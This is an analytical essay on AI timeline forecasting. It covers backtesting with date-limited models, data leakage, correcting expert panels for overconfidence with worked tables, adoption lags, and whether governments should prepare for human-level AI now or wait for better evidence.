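A more ambitious idea is to train a model only on texts written before a certain year and have it forecast what came next. A model trained on nothing later than 1930 could forecast the population of India in 1955, or whether people would reach the Moon by 1980. Researchers could score the answers the same day, and could collect thousands of long-range forecasts by repeating the exercise with other cutoffs, such as 1900 or 1950. Human experts can't be tested this way because they already know how the twentieth century turned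 out.

The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the test. A scanned book from 1925 may have an introduction from 1970, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a newspaper. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 won't work, because it was trained on text about later events. Letting a model search the web for old pages is risky too, because people edit pages without changing the date at the top.

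A small leak of later information can make a model look skilled at forecasting. Suppose a model with no forecasting skill assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question except the 15% whose answers it got from leaked text. Its Brier score would be about 0.21, slightly better than the 0.217 that Open Philanthropy's staff achieved with real forecasts. One way to detect a leak is to include questions that nobody could have answered at the time, such as the names of future presidents, because a model could do well on them only by having seen leaked information.

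Researchers can also leak knowledge of later events into the test. Someone who asks a model trained on text from before 1930 whether a single bomb will destroy a city by 1945 has chosen that question because it happened. A fair test would need questions written by people of the time, or a rule for generating them that ignores what came later. Researchers who adjust a model until its forecasts look sensible are also using their own knowledge of history. Far less text survives from before 1930 than from today, so the model may forecast badly because it had too little to learn from.

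Researchers can immediately check whether any long-range forecast is consistent. Someone who gives human-level AI a 40% chance by 2035 can't consistently give it a 30% chance by 2040. AI models can answer enough questions for researchers to find many such contradictions, and training on short-range questions has made at least one small model's long-range forecasts more consistent. The AI researchers who expected machines to do every task 12 years before machines could solve a Millennium problem would have failed this check. But passing it doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because a forecaster who gives human-level AI no chance of ever arriving would also pass.

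## How these records should change an AI timeline

Past forecasts can justify widening an AI timeline's range if forecasters' ranges are usually too narrow, and moving its dates if forecasters are usually too early or too late. The expert panel's spring 2026 forecast can illustrate both corrections. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI exists. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

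### Removing the condition

Those three dates assume that the AI arrives before 2100. Quoting 2050 as the panel's median leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. Multiplying the probability attached to each date by 0.8 removes the assumption.

| By | If AI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is about 2057. This is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the experts' overall chances. Suppose three experts give chances of 90%, 80% and 30% that AI arrives before 2100, and chances of 80%, 20% and 50% that, if it does, it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three experts' overall chances of AI by 2050 are 72%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%.

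The error disappears if the experts who are most confident that AI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. This pattern seems likely here, but we can't confirm it from the published medians.

### Widening the range

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters should have made their ranges about 2.47 times as wide. Suppose the panel's ranges need the same correction.

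Widening the panel's range in calendar years doesn't work. The lower end, 2039, is 11 years before 2050. Multiplying that gap by 2.47 gives 27 years, which would move the lower end to 2023, three years before the experts answered.

It makes more sense to stretch the wait as a ratio, which is the same as working with its logarithm. Counting from 2026, the panel's three dates are 13, 24 and 39 years away. The new ends of the range are

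24 × (13/24)^2.47 ≈ 5 years

24 × (39/24)^2.47 ≈ 80 years

The middle half then runs from about 2031 to 2106. This range puts more than a quarter of the probability after 2100, which contradicts the condition that AI arrives before then. The contradiction arises because the 80% is itself a forecast, and the experts may be overconfident about it too.

The way out is to widen the overall forecast instead. On a logarithmic scale, the chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% happen to lie close to a bell curve, so the correction is

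new chance = Φ(z / k)

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that matches the old chance, k is the widening factor, and Φ turns z divided by k back into a chance. A 20% chance matches a z of −0.84. Dividing that by 2.47 gives −0.34, which matches a 37% chance. The table also shows a factor of 1.4, the low end of what the New York Fed's analysis implied for the same economists.

| By | Panel's overall forecast | Widened 1.4 times | Widened 2.5 times |
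|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| 2050 | 40% | 43% | 46% |
| 2065 | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| 2100 | 80% | 73% | 63% |

Correcting for overconfidence leaves the median at about 2057, but raises every probability below 50% and lowers every probability above it. An early arrival therefore becomes more likely, although people often take experts' overconfidence as a reason to worry less about AI arriving soon. On the same curve, the chance of arrival by 2036 rises from 14% to 22% with the smaller factor and to 33% with the larger.

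### How much to widen

Using the factor of 2.5 assumes that AI experts misjudge their uncertainty as badly as economists do. The economists were forecasting familiar quantities such as growth, usually no more than a year or two ahead, and they learned the results every year. The panel was estimating when a one-time event would happen, decades away and with no feedback, so its ranges may need more widening than the economists' did. Liberty Street Economics also found the economists overconfident only at horizons of about a year or more. If overconfidence keeps growing with the horizon, 2.5 could be too low.

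Other evidence suggests a smaller correction. Open Philanthropy's staff and Tetlock's nuclear specialists were fairly well calibrated without any widening. The similar factor of 2.4 from laboratory studies is based on the worst results that Soll and colleagues cite.

Widening every forecaster's range by the same factor also fails to distinguish cautious forecasters from overconfident ones. In the New York Fed's analysis, the least uncertain economists usually put the standard deviation of next year's growth below one percentage point, while the most uncertain often put it above two. Applying the same factor to both groups would make the second group's ranges too wide. AI experts probably differ at least as much in how uncertain they are.

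Disagreement among the experts is a reason to widen the range that doesn't depend on the economists. The panel's published quartiles describe a typical expert's uncertainty and leave out how much the experts differ from one another. If the spread between the experts' best guesses is as large as a typical expert's own uncertainty, the variance of everyone's forecasts combined is twice a typical expert's, and the range should be √2, or about 1.4, times as wide. Multiplying this by the economists' factor would count some of the same error twice, since one expert's range is too narrow partly because it ignores what other experts believe.

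In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide ranges on similar grounds. He says that holding a narrow range means thinking it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see things more clearly than you do. He adds that many people known for one date have wide ranges. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

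Ord's 80% range is 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. Although he argues for humility, his range is only about 1.3 times as wide as the panel's overall forecast on the logarithmic scale, well below 2.5 times.

A factor between 1.4 and 2 is easier to defend than 2.5, because a factor of 2.5 makes the forecast so flat that it uses very little of what the experts know. With that factor, the chance is already 37% by 2039 and rises by only 26 percentage points over the next 61 years.

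### Whether to move the dates as well

Widening a forecast's range doesn't move its median, so it can't correct for forecasters whose dates are consistently too late. The main argument for earlier dates is that AI has kept beating forecasts of its abilities, as Todd found over 18 months. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that test scores had already outpaced most panel members' earlier near-term expectations.

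Longer-range forecasts have also moved earlier. Forethought reproduces a graph in which the average wait predicted on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period.

If AI advances take half as long as experts expect, every wait in the panel's forecasts should be halved. That moves the panel's overall median from 2057 to 2041 and raises the chance of AI by 2039 from 20% to 43%. Widening by 2.5 raised that chance to 37%, so the two corrections have similar effects on a decision about the next 13 years. But halving the wait makes AI more likely to arrive by 2100, while widening makes it less likely.

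But nobody has measured that factor of two. Researchers were off by a factor of more than ten on the Millennium problems and hardly at all on employment. The correction also depends on the forecaster. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, so the waits in that scenario should be longer.

There are several arguments against moving the dates. The misses may share a single cause, in which case progress may later return towards what forecasters expected, as some experts told the blog Astral Codex Ten. Others told the blog that historical frequencies may be a poor starting point for AI forecasts. On AI, a forecaster with one big idea, such as that more computing power reliably makes models better, may do better than a careful one, the reverse of what Tetlock found when he compared hedgehogs with foxes.

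Tests also differ from jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this reveals very little about whether it can practise law. The work whose automation would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, is hard to test because it has no single correct answer.

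*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises a related point Ord makes about training. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, because a model can then try a problem many times and learn from what worked. To learn to run a profitable café that way, a model would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord also says nobody knows how many more layers of ability AI has to master, and that there might be one or ten.

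The panel's definition makes this objection more serious. It requires AI to outperform strong professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupations that are hardest for AI. The forecasts that AI has beaten mostly concern the tasks that are easiest for it. Those forecasting errors still justify moving the panel's dates somewhat earlier, because a model that improves faster at mathematics and programming probably improves faster at other work too, and can help with AI research. But they don't justify assuming that AI will meet the panel's standard in the last occupations as far ahead of schedule as it reached the forecast results in mathematics.

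AI's early history is another reason for caution. Herbert Simon's generation expected machines to do all human work by 1985. That mistake is weak evidence about forecasts based on today's AI, but it shows that experts can be decades too early.

People can also easily overreact to the latest news. Kokotajlo's group had already moved its dates later when, in January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, as saying that many people had done the same over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. Within months the group was moving its dates earlier again.

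The group's November forecasts rest on evidence that the spring panel didn't have. Anyone who uses them to update the panel's dates should then make a smaller correction for past forecasts' underestimates of progress, to avoid counting the same rapid progress twice.

### When AI exists and when it changes things

The panel forecast when AI will be on sale for up to five times the cost of human labour. A ministry planning pensions or schools needs to know when people will use it widely enough to change the economy, which could be much later.

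In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, they think AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone changes how trials work. They treat that obstacle as a problem to solve rather than a reason to dismiss AI.

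Electricity is the usual precedent for AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from replacing steam with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. AI reached people faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

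A delay like this would substantially change the worked example. If widespread use comes ten years after the AI goes on sale, the chance of widespread use by 2050 is the chance that the AI exists by 2040, which is about 22% on the panel's forecast instead of 40%. Ord thinks even a superintelligent AI might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become able to do a senior job, depending on the job. Running a large company, for example, takes experience of crises that come once a decade, and extra copies of an AI can't get that experience any sooner.

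People who expect short timelines reply that this looks at the wrong adopters. The AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that hospitals and courts are among the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive users will determine the speed of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding that they should. It is most concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models for research, and it expects that research to produce AI that can remove many of the other obstacles.

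This reply is convincing about AI companies, which already use their newest models every day, but less convincing about everything else. Doctors can check treatment plans with a chatbot, but that doesn't make clinical trials any shorter, and large effects on GDP and employment haven't appeared yet. Even for AI companies, the reply depends on how well AI can do research whose results are hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for them.

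AI could also have large effects before it reaches human level. In the spring survey, experts estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, they gave a 35% chance of level 9 or above, well over the roughly 20% chance of human-level AI by then that the panel's medians imply. The comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians, but at least some experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of human-level AI.

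So the choice of date depends on the decision. Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development should use the capability date, or an earlier one, since AI could automate AI research before it can do every office job. A pension planner should allow for years of adoption, though weaker AI could change a good deal in the meantime.

### Wait or prepare

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that AI is hard to predict. Some say governments should learn more before acting, and others say governments should prepare now because there may be no time later.

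The argument for waiting is that early measures may address the wrong problem and be hard to undo. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which hasn't happened, while few foresaw that chatbots' flattery might contribute to delusions. It considers AI's technical progress more predictable than its social effects, so even a perfect timeline wouldn't show which harms to prepare for. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI resembles earlier technologies. It recommends reducing the uncertainty and making society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

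Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a gradual approach of this kind, in which governments first require companies to disclose more and then use the evidence to write stricter rules. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, too soon for two rounds of legislation. This is a fair objection to Amodei's position, but it is much weaker against someone who accepts the panel's dates.

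Ord's argument for preparing early doesn't require a short timeline. He compares a government that picks whichever date suits it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until AI is already transforming the world, when a government that waited for certainty would have only crude responses left.

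The worked example only partly supports Ord. Suppose a useful preparation, such as setting up a new regulator with experienced staff, takes ten years.

| Ten years of preparation | Chance AI comes first, panel's forecast | Chance AI comes first, widened 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Starting in 2026 | 14% | 33% |
| Starting in 2036 | 33% | 43% |

Starting late raises the chance of finishing too late by 19 percentage points on the panel's forecast, but by only 10 on the wider one. Widening the forecast puts more probability in the next few years, when a ten-year project would be too late even if it started now, and more in the far future, when it could start late and still finish in time. Greater uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily make delay more harmful. It mainly strengthens the case for preparations that governments can finish quickly.

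Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a book that takes five years to have influence keeps about 80% of its expected value. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take a decade. Different people can prepare for different dates, which is easier than everyone planning for all of them.

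The two camps have different timelines but agree on a number of measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists several, including transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, and giving governments the ability to track AI progress. Most of these would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2028 or 2060, and better tracking would also reduce the uncertainty that makes people want to wait.

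The case for a pause in development depends much more on the date. Lifland and colleagues call urgently for one because they expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they are right, waiting even a year for better evidence could be too long. If the panel's median is closer to the truth, a pause starting now would give up decades of benefits from AI or, more likely, end long before the danger came.
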